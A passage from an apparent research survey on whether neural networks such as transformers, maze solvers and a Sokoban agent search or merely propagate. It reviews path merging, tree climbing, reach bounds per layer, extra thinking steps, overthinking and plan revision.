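where $x_0$ is the unsolved maze and $x_1$ the solved one, and it teaches the network to move along that line. A route pixel starts white and ends red, so its green and blue values fall steadily from 1 to 0, and at time $t$ they are $1-t$. If a pixel counts as red once those values drop below a fixed threshold of about 0.3, every route pixel in every maze will pass the threshold at about $t=0.70$. This would explain why the time was the same in all 20 mazes, whatever their layout, which is hard to square with a process that needs longer for harder mazes.

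Other results in the paper fit this explanation. Medeiros reports that a faint pink often appears along the entire route during the first three of ten steps, long before the measured onset. The predicted route also overlaps the true one nearly as much with five steps (96.9%) as with a hundred (97.3%). The network has probably found the route by the end of its first pass, and the later steps mostly deepen the colour. The route's simultaneous appearance is therefore evidence about the order in which the picture changes colour, but not about whether the transformer's eight blocks assembled the route piece by piece within that first pass.

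## How transformers assemble routes layer by layer

A transformer can work out two distant stretches of a route separately and join them in a single layer, because attention moves information between any two positions. The Sokoban agent and the convolutional maze solvers can't do this because they pass marks only between nearby squares.

### How one layer joins two stretches

An attention layer contains one or more attention heads. Each head computes three lists of numbers from every position's hidden state: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the head compares its query with the keys of all positions, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and adds the weighted average of the values to the position's hidden state. When one key matches much better than the rest, the average is nearly a copy of the value that goes with that key.

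For example, a graph might have eight nodes in a row, with one-way links from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and so on up to 8. At each node's position in the input, the network stores a set of nodes reachable from that node. At first, the set contains only the node itself and its successor. Each layer then finds the farthest node in each set and adds a copy of that node's set.

| Stored at node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
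|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–7 | 7–8 | 8 |
| After one join | 1–3 | 2–4 | 3–5 | 4–6 | 5–7 | 6–8 | 7–8 | 8 |
| After two joins | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 | 4–8 | 5–8 | 6–8 | 7–8 | 8 |
| After three joins | 1–8 | 2–8 | 3–8 | 4–8 | 5–8 | 6–8 | 7–8 | 8 |

The reach of node 1 grows from one link to two, to four, and then to the end of the chain, seven links away. It doubles because the node that it copies from has been extending its own set in the meantime. Let $r_k(i,j)$ be 1 if the set at node $i$ contains node $j$ after $k$ joins, and 0 otherwise. Then

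$$r_{k+1}(i,j) = \max_m\ r_k(i,m)\, r_k(m,j).$$

Flood fill from node $i$ follows the same rule, except that the second factor is always the original list of links. At each tick it can add only the neighbours of nodes it has already marked, so it needs seven ticks to get from node 1 to node 8. Joining needs three layers, plus one to collect the links from the input. On a chain of 1,025 nodes, joining needs 11 layers in total, while flood fill needs 1,024 ticks.

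Joining takes fewer steps than flood fill but needs more storage. Flood fill from one start needs one mark per node. Joining needs a whole set of marks at every node, because node 1 can copy from node 5 only if node 5 already stores the set of nodes it can reach. On the chain of 1,025 nodes, that is about a million marks instead of about a thousand, and most of them are for starting points other than the one in the question.

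A set of reachable nodes also doesn't show which route leads to the goal. Suppose node 2 has a second link, to a branch that ends after a few nodes. The set at node 1 then contains the nodes on that branch as well as node 8. To choose a step at node 2, the network has to check which of that node's two successors has the goal in its set. Repeating this check at each node gives the whole route.

### Path merging in trained networks

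In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this procedure in small transformers and called it path merging. Each input listed the one-way links of a graph without cycles in random order, followed by a start and a goal. The network had to predict the next node on a path to the goal. The network had six layers with one attention head each, and every position could read from every other, including later ones.

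They measured the difficulty of an example by its look-ahead. Let $P$ be the path from the start to the goal and $S_i$ the other branches that leave the start. The look-ahead is

$$L = \min\{|P|,\ \max_i |S_i|\}.$$

Following the branches until one reaches the goal identifies the correct first step, and so does following every wrong branch until it ends. The look-ahead is the number of steps the shorter method takes. If the goal is eight links away but the only wrong branch ends after three, the look-ahead is three.

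In ordinary random graphs the look-ahead is usually 1 or 2, and a network trained on them had low accuracy even at 5. The researchers therefore wrote a generator that made every look-ahead equally common and removed clues that would let a network guess. On graphs of up to 41 nodes, where the look-ahead can't exceed 20, a network trained on 883 million such examples was nearly perfect on all the kinds of graph they tested. A network trained only on look-aheads up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

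To find out how the network did this, the researchers changed its attention weights one at a time and kept those that affected the answer. They then altered the input, such as by renaming a node, to learn which facts had directed the attention at each of these weights. They linked the attention operations they had kept into a chain from input to answer. An input counted as explained if, for every node on the path, an unbroken sequence of merges led from that node's position in the first layer to the final position in the last. They applied this test to 2,000 inputs and reported that path merging explains almost all examples in the trained networks, while the same method did not find it in an untrained one.

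The method discards any operation that is neither a merge nor a copy from a node reachable from the start or the goal, so the researchers acknowledge that it would miss a shortcut the network used alongside merging. The method also found many merges that joined smaller sets than the network had available. Five doublings cover 32 steps, so a six-layer network has more layers than it needs, and training gave it no reason to double every time. This probably explains why the network trained on routes of up to 12 steps didn't extend to 20.

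In eight-layer networks, with 14 training runs for each graph size, the share of runs that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. At a fixed size of 31 nodes, bigger networks reached an early plateau sooner but needed no fewer examples to get past it. Eight layers are enough for the procedure, since these graphs need only a few doublings, but training often fails to find it. These were small networks trained from scratch, and the researchers leave open whether much larger ones, or a different order of training examples, would do better.

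### Climbing a tree from the goal

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer that outputs complete routes through trees. Each tree had 16 nodes, with at most two children per node. The input listed the tree's links in shuffled order, followed by the goal and then the root. The goal was always a leaf (a node without children). The network had six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million weights. After training on 150,000 trees, it gave the full correct route from root to goal for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

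The network can trace a path up from the goal to the root without choosing between nodes because every node has one parent, whereas on the way down it may have to choose between two children at every node. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) similarly says that in tree tasks, a network has to find the path up first and then reverse it to get the path down.

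The trained network traces the route backward from the goal, moving from child to parent. Its first layer copies the name of each parent into the position of its child, so that one position holds the whole link. A probe for the link at that position scored an F1 of 0.11 before this layer and 1.00 after it. The first layer also copies the goal to the last position of the input. In each later layer, the attention head at the last position finds the link whose child is the node reached most recently and copies that link's parent. A network with six layers can therefore climb five links.

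If this account is right, the head in layer $\ell$ contributes only the name of the node $\ell-1$ links above the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this by replacing the head's output with its output on a different tree that has the same node in that position. For goals up to five links away, the network kept close to 100% of its performance.

For longer routes, the model has to join partial routes built at different positions. Suppose the route runs from root 1 to goal 8 along the chain used above. By the end of layer 4, the last position has climbed from 8 to 5. Meanwhile, other positions, such as those of commas, which hold nothing the task needs, have climbed from other nodes. If one of them started at 5, it has reached 2 by the same layer. The last two layers can copy this partial route to the last position. The two partial routes overlap at node 5, and the combined route shows that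 the first step from 1 is to 2.

A probe on these spare positions recovered the expected stretch with an F1 of 0.93. The researchers also replaced the contents of these positions after layer 4 with those from another tree. This had no effect when the goal was up to four links away, very little effect at five links, and a large effect beyond that. The network therefore uses the stretches only when climbing from the goal alone would not reach far enough.

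This is the clearest case of a transformer building a route in stages. Each layer adds the next node to a path that the hidden state already represents, which is plan extension, and the last layers add a whole stretch at once. The stored path nearly meets the three conditions for a partial plan, but the researchers did not show that the network follows a different route when they write one into the hidden state. In their swaps on the spare positions, they measured how far the network's preference for the correct node dropped, which shows that the network depends on the stretch but not that the stretch controls the route.

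The network also has a fallback for goals it can't reach by climbing and joining. Its last two layers raise the scores of the current node's children that have children of their own. The goal is a leaf, so if it is more than one link away, the next node on the route can't be a leaf. This rule often leaves only one candidate, but when both children have descendants, the network's choice between them is a guess.

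Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only inputs that list the links from the leaves upwards, although they trained the model on shuffled lists. They report from preliminary observations that other orders lead to similar mechanisms, but with different spare positions.

### How far a given number of layers can reach

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that a simplified transformer can triple its reach at each layer, not just double it. The task is to determine, for every pair of nodes in a graph with two-way links, whether a path connects them. The input is the matrix $A$, which has a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ are linked or identical. The same entry of $A^k$ is positive exactly when the two nodes are at most $k$ links apart.

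The simplified network appends each layer's result to the hidden state instead of adding it. It starts with $h_0 = [I, A]$, the identity matrix beside $A$. Leaving out a constant factor and setting the trainable weights to the identity, each attention layer computes $h h^\top h$. In the first layer this gives

$$h_0 h_0^\top h_0 = (I + A^2)\,[I, A] = [\,I + A^2,\ A + A^3\,],$$

which already covers paths of three links. The second layer multiplies three matrices that each contain powers up to $A^3$, and so reaches $A^9$.

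The extra factor comes from how the layer chooses where to copy from. In the example with eight nodes, a node copied only from nodes already in its set. Here, two nodes match if their sets overlap at all, so with a reach of $r$ they can be $2r$ apart. The copied set extends another $r$ beyond the second node, so the new reach is $3r$.

Ye and colleagues also proved that the network can't do better, because for any choice of non-negative weights it gives wrong answers on some graph with two connected nodes $3^L + 1$ links apart. Trained networks had nearly the same limit even when their weights could be negative. With two layers, accuracy was at least 99% for pairs up to nine links apart and unreliable beyond that. With three layers, the limit was 27 links. A standard two-layer transformer had the same limit as the simplified one.

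The table shows how many links each method covers. The column for doubling includes one layer for collecting the links, which climbing also needs. The column for tripling doesn't, because the input for that method already has a row for each node.

| Layers | Spreading to neighbours | Climbing from the goal | Doubling | Tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 27 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 32 | 729 |
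| 12 | 12 | 11 | 2,048 | 531,441 |

These are upper limits, and a network may learn a different method that works well enough on its training data. Ye and colleagues first trained two-layer transformers on sparse random graphs of 20 nodes. The networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but their accuracy fell nearly to zero on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes. The longest path in such a chain has nine links, which two layers can handle. The networks had instead learned to count each node's links, which works on random graphs because two nodes with many links each are probably connected.

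To explain this, the researchers showed that if a network treats all node names alike, the weights of each layer split into two parts. One part combines information only along links and computes the powers of $A$. The other uses only the number of links at each node. Early in training both parts grow, because both help with easy pairs. After that, their growth depends on the training data. If every connected pair is within reach, the first part classifies them all correctly, and the second only adds error by predicting connections between unconnected nodes. But when many connected pairs are too far apart, the first part can't detect them and only counting links reduces the error, so the second part keeps growing.

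The researchers therefore trained the standard two-layer network again, using only graphs with no two connected nodes more than nine links apart, and it solved the pairs of chains. It also improved on pairs of separate, fully linked groups, where link counts are most misleading. A small share of graphs beyond the limit did no harm, but the training set did need graphs at the limit. A one-layer network, whose limit is three links, failed on paths of three links when its training graphs stopped at two.

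The proofs about training assume non-negative weights and a particular symmetry, and the experiments used networks with at most three layers. Still, the result suggests two possible reasons why a transformer can't handle long routes: it may have too few layers, or it may have learned a shortcut from training examples that were too hard for it. Overly hard examples don't explain why Saparov and colleagues' networks struggled with large graphs, since those networks were trained on examples within their capacity.

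### Reachability inside a pass, search across passes

These results all concern a single pass through the network. A transformer that generates text runs one pass per token and can read what it has already written, so it can also search by writing out the steps. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) analyses a transformer that writes out a depth-first search node by node, including backtracking from dead ends.

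A transformer needs only two layers to carry out a depth-first search. The first layer copies the start of each link into the position of its end. The second has two heads that score the possible next nodes. The forward head gives points to every node that the current one links to and takes points away from nodes already in the written trace. The other head gives fewer points to the node from which the search first reached the current one. The model picks the node with the highest score, so the search moves to an unvisited linked node if there is one and otherwise goes back.

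This is search in the narrow sense, but no layer does it alone. Each forward pass picks one next node by a fixed scoring rule, and the written trace lets the model return to earlier nodes.

Ma and Sojoudi proved that training can find the weights of the second layer when the first layer is held fixed and all training examples come from one graph with its nodes renamed. In their experiment with 16-node graphs, the trained model eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 test positions, taken from 300 random graphs. Saparov and colleagues trained three-layer transformers from random weights to continue a depth-first search. The networks learned the task at every graph size tested, but they had more difficulty as graphs grew, and adding weights didn't help. The two findings are compatible because Ma and Sojoudi's proof starts from a network whose first layer is already right.

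A further result connects written search with the joining of reachable sets. For a network with $k \ge 3$ layers, Ma and Sojoudi constructed weights that check, before each move, which unvisited successors are close enough to the goal. The network can look ahead

$$L = 1 + 2^{k-3}$$

links, which is 9 for six layers. If some successor passes the check, the search goes there, and if none does, it continues as an ordinary depth-first search. So the layers spread reachability without favouring a branch, and the written steps commit to branches and return from them. The construction is a hybrid of propagation and search, like the hybrid constraint solvers described earlier. Nobody trained this deeper network, however, so it shows what weights could do and not what training produces. The researchers also point out that the check alone doesn't make routes shortest, nor does it guarantee a shorter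 search in the worst case.

### Transformers that store a map of the maze

Several groups have trained transformers on mazes written as text. The input lists the links between neighbouring cells in random order, then the start and the exit, and the network writes the route cell by cell. Much of what researchers found inside these networks concerns the map of the maze rather than the route.

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained probes on the hidden state of a single token, the marker that begins the route. The probes reconstructed nearly every wall of the maze from the state after layer 2 of 12, and did worse at later layers. They also found an attention head that attends mostly to cells one step away along an open passage while the network writes the route.

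The researchers say this evidence is correlational. The map became readable at about the time in training when the network's accuracy rose sharply, which suggests that the network uses it. But some networks in their wider comparison did well even though probes couldn't recover a map from them. On 6×6 mazes, 99.2% of the best network's routes reached the exit, but only 84.0% stayed within the passages.

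*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) showed that the map does affect behaviour. The researchers studied two six-layer transformers that solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. In the first layer, some attention heads copy the names of two linked cells to the semicolon that follows them, much as the first layer of the tree network gathers a parent and its child in one position. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a hidden state using a few active features from a large set. One transformer had a separate feature for each link in the maze, while the other represented each link with a shared feature plus a specific one.

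Switching such a feature on or off could make the network write a route for a different maze from the one in its input. Adding a link this way worked better than removing one. The network also handled more links than it was trained on when the researchers added them this way, but it failed when the same links appeared in the input text.

These edits resemble the ones in the Sokoban experiments, but Spies and colleagues changed where the passages are, whereas Bush and colleagues wrote the agent's future moves into its hidden state. A map of the passages doesn't favour any route and would be the same for every start and exit, so it is an input to planning, like the list of links in the tree network. Both maze studies leave open how the later layers get from the map to the next cell. Those layers could join sets, climb back from the exit or fill in dead ends.

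A third study, *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues, 2024), looked only at behaviour. It compared two ways of training transformers with eight million weights on 100,000 mazes. The usual way trains the network to predict each token from those before it. The other hides a random part of the text, anywhere from none to all of it, and trains the network to fill in the gaps from the rest. At test time, both kinds of network wrote the route one token at a time, and a route counted as correct only if every cell was right.

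| Maze size | 5×5 | 10×10 | 15×15 | 20×20 | 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token training (%) | 100 | 45.2 | 24.4 | 20.6 | 18.8 |
| Training with hidden parts (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93.8 |

The gap probably arises because next-token training shows the network the correct route so far. The next cell is then usually the only way forward in the corridor, and only forks require knowing what lies ahead. When a long stretch is hidden, the network has to work out cells many steps from anything it can see, and it can work from the exit as well as from the start. The comparison is imperfect because each kind of training used the transformer design that suited it best. And since nobody examined the layers, the better network may have a different procedure or just a more reliable version of the same one.

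None of the three maze studies shows a transformer building a route layer by layer. The first two establish that transformers form an organised map of the maze early on, and the third shows that the training objective strongly affects what they can do with that map.

### Keeping every branch

Saparov and colleagues describe their networks as performing search at every node in parallel. This is correct in the broad sense of search, because the networks explore graphs they have never seen and find a step that leads to the goal.

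Path merging isn't search in the narrow sense, because it keeps every node it can reach and doesn't prioritize any of them. Its sets only grow, so, like flood fill, it never has to backtrack. The network does choose between branches at the end, when it compares the start node's successors, but by then it has already established which of them lead to the goal, without first committing to one.

The tree network is no closer to narrow search. Climbing from the goal involves no alternatives, and the network climbs from other nodes in parallel, so it never favours the climbs that turn out to be useless. The closest it comes to a provisional preference is the fallback that raises the scores of children with children of their own. This fallback ranks branches before the network has established where they lead, but it acts in the last layers, when no computation is left to check the guess. The network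 then writes the preferred child down as part of its answer, and it can't go back because it learned from routes that never turn back. The fallback is therefore closer to hill climbing than to A*.

Flood fill extends the set of reachable nodes by one link per step, but joining reachable sets can extend it by several links in a single layer. A node seven links away can therefore enter the set in the same layer as one five links away. A route that appears suddenly in a late layer is not evidence that the network has compared plans or had an insight, because three rounds of copying would produce the same pattern.

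A transformer's fixed depth limits the length of the route it can assemble in one pass. A recurrent maze solver can run for more iterations when the maze gets bigger, but an ordinary transformer runs each layer once per pass, whatever the input. Writing out the route one node at a time doesn't remove the limit. Each new token brings another pass, and each correct step brings the goal closer, but the network has to choose the first step when the goal is farthest away. In the mazes of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, the best network was least accurate on the first move away from the start, getting 86.7% right, compared with 98.0% for a random cell of the route.

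When each layer doubles or triples the length of the routes a transformer can assemble, twelve layers would be enough for any maze in these studies. Storage is the tighter limit, because joining routes requires a set of reachable states for every state from which a route might continue. On the 8×8 Sokoban board, a full table of which arrangement leads to which would have more than $10^{15}$ entries, and path merging has no rule for deciding which entries to leave out.

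## What a gain from extra computation shows

A recurrent network can run for longer than it did in training, so researchers can give it extra steps on the same problem and check whether its answers improve. Planning could explain an improvement, since people also solve hard puzzles better when they have more time. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about a replication of the DRC agent, calls such a gain "highly suggestive of planning". But procedures that never compare plans can also do better with more steps.

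### Extra time before the first move

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour instead of mechanism. They expected a planner to handle unfamiliar levels, learn from few examples and make good use of extra time. To test the last of these, they replaced up to ten of the agent's first actions with one that does nothing, so the network ran extra ticks on an unchanged board. They tested five trained DRC networks on 5,000 medium-difficulty levels, each of which a smaller agent had failed to solve in ten attempts. The success rate rose by about 5%. A fully connected LSTM, whose hidden state isn't laid out like the board, gained nothing. Guez and colleagues concluded that the DRC has "one of the essential properties of a planning algorithm".

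In their 2024 replication, Taufeeque and colleagues called these idle moves thinking steps. Six of them raised the success rate by 4.7%, and more than 16 lowered it slightly. The agent solved some levels only with thinking steps. Without them, it pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too early in those levels. In one, it nudged a box one square right and then placed another box, after which it could no longer get a third box to its target. With six thinking steps, it placed the boxes in an order that worked. Thinking steps helped more on levels with longer solutions.

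Most of this gain appeared within the first 70 million training steps. Later it held steady on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones, and the researchers suspect that the agent had learned when to take extra time on its own. A network that gains nothing from extra computation may already be doing enough, so the lack of a gain isn't evidence against planning.

Bush and colleagues kept their agent still for five moves, or 15 ticks, in 1,000 episodes, and used probes to read its planned walks and pushes after every tick. The plans matched the agent's later behaviour increasingly well as the ticks passed. They also saved a copy of the agent after every million transitions for the first 50 million of its training. For each copy, they measured how well the probes could read the plan and how many more of 1,000 medium levels the agent solved with the five idle moves. The two measures rose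 together, and the agent benefited reliably from the idle moves only once the probes could read its plan.

Many abilities improve during training, so two can improve together without being connected. But Bush and colleagues had also changed the agent's behaviour by editing its plan, so the better plans probably caused at least part of the gain. This connection still doesn't show how the plans improve, because a route that grows by a fixed local rule would also match the agent's later moves better with every tick.

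### Pacing

The agent sometimes takes extra time without being forced to, by walking in a loop back to where it started without touching a box. Each move subtracts 0.1 points, but solving a level earns 10, so a short delay can be worthwhile if it makes success more likely. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of them starting within the first five moves.

Several experiments suggest that most of the pacing gives the network time to compute. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of idle moves, the agent then followed the same path as it had after the cycle for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. They trained new agents that could choose to stand still, with a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1 points. Agents with a smaller penalty stood still more often, but the total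 time spent on cycles and standing still barely changed.

The probes also show the plan improving faster during cycles. Its F1 score rose by 0.96 percentage points per move, compared with 0.60 at the same point in other episodes. But the plans were worse when a cycle started (51% against 68%), so they had more room to improve. The researchers matched the two groups by move number, not by plan quality, so the pacing may not have caused the faster improvement.

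Pacing shows that training favoured delaying a push when the plan was unfinished. Delaying helps any method that takes time to produce an answer, including one that spreads marks at a fixed speed.

### The same gain without comparing plans

Value iteration on the earlier maze reproduces much of this behaviour. In the version with a penalised second exit, the best first move switched from down to right at the eighth iteration. An agent that runs three iterations per move therefore goes down and ends up with −12 points. If it first stands still for two moves, it has run nine iterations by the time it sets off, so it goes right and ends up with −10 points, including the 2 points lost to the delay.

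This agent is short-sighted when it has to move early, does better with extra time, and benefits most when the good exit is far away. If it learned from rewards, it would have a reason to pace. Yet it never provisionally favours one route while it checks another. Guez and colleagues' behavioural test would count it as a planner. That is reasonable for search in the broad sense, but the test can't establish search in the narrow sense.

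### How many steps each procedure needs

Looking at how the number of steps depends on the maze is more informative. Suppose a fork at the start leads to a correct route of $d$ steps and a false branch of $b$ steps that ends in a wall. Flood fill extends along both at once, so it reaches the exit after about $d/k$ ticks, where $k$ is the number of squares a mark can travel per tick. Depth-first search that takes the false branch first needs $2b + d$ steps, because it goes to the wall and back before following the correct route.

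The table gives the number of steps each procedure needs, assuming marks travel one square per tick. It also includes dead-end filling, which the maze networks seem to have learned.

| Procedure | Steps needed | $d=20$, $b=0$ | $d=20$, $b=15$ | $d=40$, $b=15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood fill | $d$ | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Growth from both ends | $d/2$ | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Reach doubling | $\log_2 d$, rounded up | 5 | 5 | 6 |
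| Dead-end filling | $b$ | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Depth-first search, false branch first | $d+2b$ | 20 | 50 | 70 |

At the DRC's maximum speed of three squares per tick, flood fill would need 7 ticks for $d=20$, and growth from both ends would need 4. The false branch doesn't affect either number, but it adds 30 steps to the depth-first search. Lengthening the branch while keeping the route the same should therefore distinguish depth-first search from the other two procedures.

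However, a step count that rises with $b$ doesn't prove that the network backtracks. Dead-end filling also takes longer when the false branch is longer, although it never commits to a branch. In the middle case, a breadth-first search that handles one cell per step would need about 35 steps, because it works through both corridors. A depth-first search that jumps straight back to the fork instead of retracing its path would also need about 35.

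Adding more false branches would help distinguish the procedures. With three false branches, each 15 steps long, depth-first search would need up to 110 steps, whereas dead-end filling would still need 15 because it shortens all the branches at once. Mirroring the maze would help too. A depth-first search that always tries left before right would need 50 steps in one version and 20 in the other, while breadth-first search and the other procedures in the table would each need the same number in both.

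### Evidence on the step counts

In Sokoban, the levels that Taufeeque and colleagues' agent solved only with more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions, as all the procedures in the table except dead-end filling predict. But levels with longer solutions usually also have more wrong turns, so this result can't separate the effect of $d$ from that of $b$.

The researchers also ran A* on the levels and recorded how many states it expanded. A* expands more states on a level with many pushes that look useful but aren't, so an agent that explored options one at a time in a similar order should need more time there. They found no correlation between the agent's thinking time and the number of states A* expanded. This fits a process that spreads along many routes at once. But A* scored each state by how far each box was from its nearest target, and an agent with a different heuristic would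 find different levels difficult. The researchers concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't explicitly generate and compare several plans.

The zig-zag levels vary the route length more cleanly. Extra thinking steps never helped the agent on the sizes it failed. The limit was the fading of the marks described earlier, not the time available, so this result is not good evidence against flood fill, even though flood fill would normally reach the end given enough steps.

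On a 13×17 level, the agent succeeded with 128 thinking steps but not with 64. In 64 steps it runs 576 convolutions, enough for a mark to travel more than twice as many squares as the board has. Flood fill for a single box would have finished well before then, so something else must have taken the extra time, perhaps conflicts between boxes. The success may also have been luck, because the researchers tried seven amounts of extra time on each of these larger levels, and a plan that keeps changing could be right at one of them by chance.

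None of these comparisons varies the wrong branches while holding the route length fixed. The look-ahead that Saparov and colleagues used for their graph tasks doesn't do this either, because it is the length of the route or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter. Their networks also had a fixed number of layers, so their results show which problems fit into those layers, not how many steps a problem takes.

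### When further steps make answers worse

Extra steps can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one, as they did in the early recurrent maze networks. Bansal and colleagues called this overthinking, and 2026 work on looped transformers reports similar failures.

In *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) ran TRM, a small looped transformer, on very hard Sudoku puzzles. It solved 62.2% of them after 468 layers of computation but only 58.1% after 1,872. Within 36 more updates of its hidden state, it lost 19.7% of the solutions it had found fairly early. The size of this loss may not be typical, because Li and colleagues trained this TRM with the schedule for their own design. Another TRM, which they trained with TRM's published recipe, solved 73.6%.

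In *RecurTrace*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) repeated three middle layers of a language model with 1.7 billion weights. They left the original weights unchanged and trained only the parts they added for looping. On 2,400 questions from MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, the model was most accurate with two passes through these layers.

| Passes through the repeated layers | 1 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
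|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 50.0 | 54.7 | 53.6 | 47.5 |

The low score at 16 passes may come from running the network for more passes than the maximum of eight used in training. Choosing the best number of passes for each question, with the answers known, would give a score of 61.0%. So the network answered about 6% of the questions correctly with some other number of passes but not with two, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

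*LoopCoder-v2* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a steeper drop with a different cause. The researchers trained a separate language model of seven billion weights for each number of loops. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, the versions with one, two and three loops scored 43.0%, 64.4% and 27.6%. Each model ran the number of loops it was trained with, so none lost a correct answer by running too long. The researchers attribute the drop to a shortcut that lets the loops run in parallel. From the second loop on, each token receives the previous loop's result for the token before it instead of its own. This mismatch does about the same harm in every loop, while the benefit of further loops shrinks.

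Overthinking, where a network loses a correct answer as it keeps computing, doesn't distinguish search from propagation any better than a gain does. Exact flood fill never removes a mark, so it can't lose a route, and neither can depth-first search that stops at the exit. Networks that lose correct answers must be running something less exact. This could be a spreading rule that slowly amplifies small errors, or a search without a stopping rule that finds the solution and then continues past it.

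### When the state settles

If a network keeps its answer however long it runs, this may look like evidence that it has checked the answer and found it correct. Li and colleagues built a looped transformer, InfiLoop, that behaves this way. In TRM, each new output $z_t$ of the repeated block replaces the hidden state. InfiLoop moves the state only part of the way towards the new output:

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + \gamma_t\,(z_t - h_{t-1}).$$

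The step size $\gamma_t$, between 0 and 1, depends on a learned score for the new output and on the accumulated weight of earlier outputs. Every puzzle InfiLoop solved stayed solved for at least 36 more updates, during which its state changed by about 0.3% per update. The changes in TRM's state first settled at about 3% but later grew to 10%. InfiLoop also kept solving new puzzles, reaching 90.9% after the same 1,872 layers and 97.9% in its best configuration.

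The equation shows that a small step size can keep the state stable even if the block outputs something different each time. According to Li and colleagues, the step size drops after a puzzle is solved, but the network also gives little weight to new outputs while the puzzle is still unsolved. They interpret the pattern as self-verification. The score is computed for one Sudoku square at a time, so any check of a whole row or column must happen inside the repeated block. The measurements of how far the state moves cover only solved puzzles, so they don't show whether it also settles on wrong answers.

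Flood fill, dead-end filling and value iteration also settle into a stable state, although they never compare plans. Simple elimination in Sudoku can settle with squares still empty, so a stable state may not be a solution. The maze network DT-Net often kept alternating between two hidden states while its answers stayed correct, so a changing state doesn't mean the answer is wrong.

The answer a network settles on can be more informative than the fact that it settles. If a maze has two equally short routes and the network settles on one, it has chosen between them, which plain flood fill has no rule for doing. But hill climbing also ends with a single route, and so does a spreading rule slightly biased towards one direction. To find out whether the network could have returned to the other route, researchers have to look at what happens before its state settles.

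## Whether revising a plan separates search from propagation

A network that drops one route and adopts another seems to have tried the first and found that it didn't work. Propagation, which only spreads a mark, never tries and rejects a route. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) apply this reasoning to a looped transformer that answers multiple-choice questions. They read its leading answer after every loop and count a backtracking event when one answer leads for at least three loops in a row, a different one later leads for at least three, and the network ends on the later one. They treat these reversals as evidence that the network searches.

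The argument has three premises:

1. Propagation only adds what the input and the neighbouring marks already justify, so it never withdraws anything.
2. A procedure that favours a branch before it has established where the branch leads must be able to withdraw it.
3. A procedure that withdraws a branch because its consequences failed has evaluated that branch.

If all three premises hold, a network that revises its plan is doing more than propagating and has evaluated an alternative, so it searches. The premises fit flood fill and depth-first search well, but other familiar procedures raise problems for each premise.

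### Propagation that takes marks away

Dead-end filling discards cells that it never chose, but it still fits the claim that propagation only adds if a mark means "discarded" instead of "still possible". Dead-end filling then only adds marks, and so does eliminating digits in Sudoku. However, this weakens the argument that revision separates search from propagation. A researcher who reads a hidden state doesn't know in advance what its marks stand for, so a corridor that vanishes from the picture may be one that the network has just marked as discarded.

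A stricter version of the premise avoids this problem by requiring that propagation change each position in only one direction, so that nothing disappears once it has appeared. But this version fails when two such processes run in sequence. Earle, Togelius and colleagues (2023), in *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata*, trained networks to find shortest paths in mazes by repeatedly applying the same small convolution. In their example, the network first activates every free cell, then strengthens the cells between the start and the target while the rest gradually fade. A dead-end corridor therefore appears and disappears, although the network never selected it over any other.

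Propagation must also remove marks when the maze changes while it is running. Take the five-by-five maze from earlier, with every cell labelled with its distance from the start, and let a wall appear at (2,1), just below the start. The seven cells of the lower corridor beyond it are now out of reach. The plain rule never changes a mark once it has placed it, so it would keep them all. A rule that recomputes each label from the neighbours can correct this:

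$$d_{t+1}(x) = 1 + \min_{y \in N(x)} d_t(y),$$

with the start fixed at 0. In an unchanged maze this gives the same labels as flood fill. After the wall appears, the cut-off cells have only one another's labels to go by, and the labels climb:

| Tick | (3,1) | (3,2) | (3,3) | (4,3) | (5,3) | (5,2) | (5,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
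| 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 7 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The maze now has 16 free cells, so no real distance can exceed 15. If the rule erases any label above 15, all seven are gone by tick 14. The procedure has withdrawn a whole corridor through updates between neighbouring cells, without ever prioritizing it over another.

This matters for experiments that change the board. Bush and colleagues' examples of search-like planning include levels in which a wall appears partway through and blocks the obvious route. Their agent forms a new plan there, but a labelling rule like this one would also replace its old route. Ordinary play has the same problem, since every push changes the board. The clearest evidence about revision therefore comes from ticks when the input stays the same.

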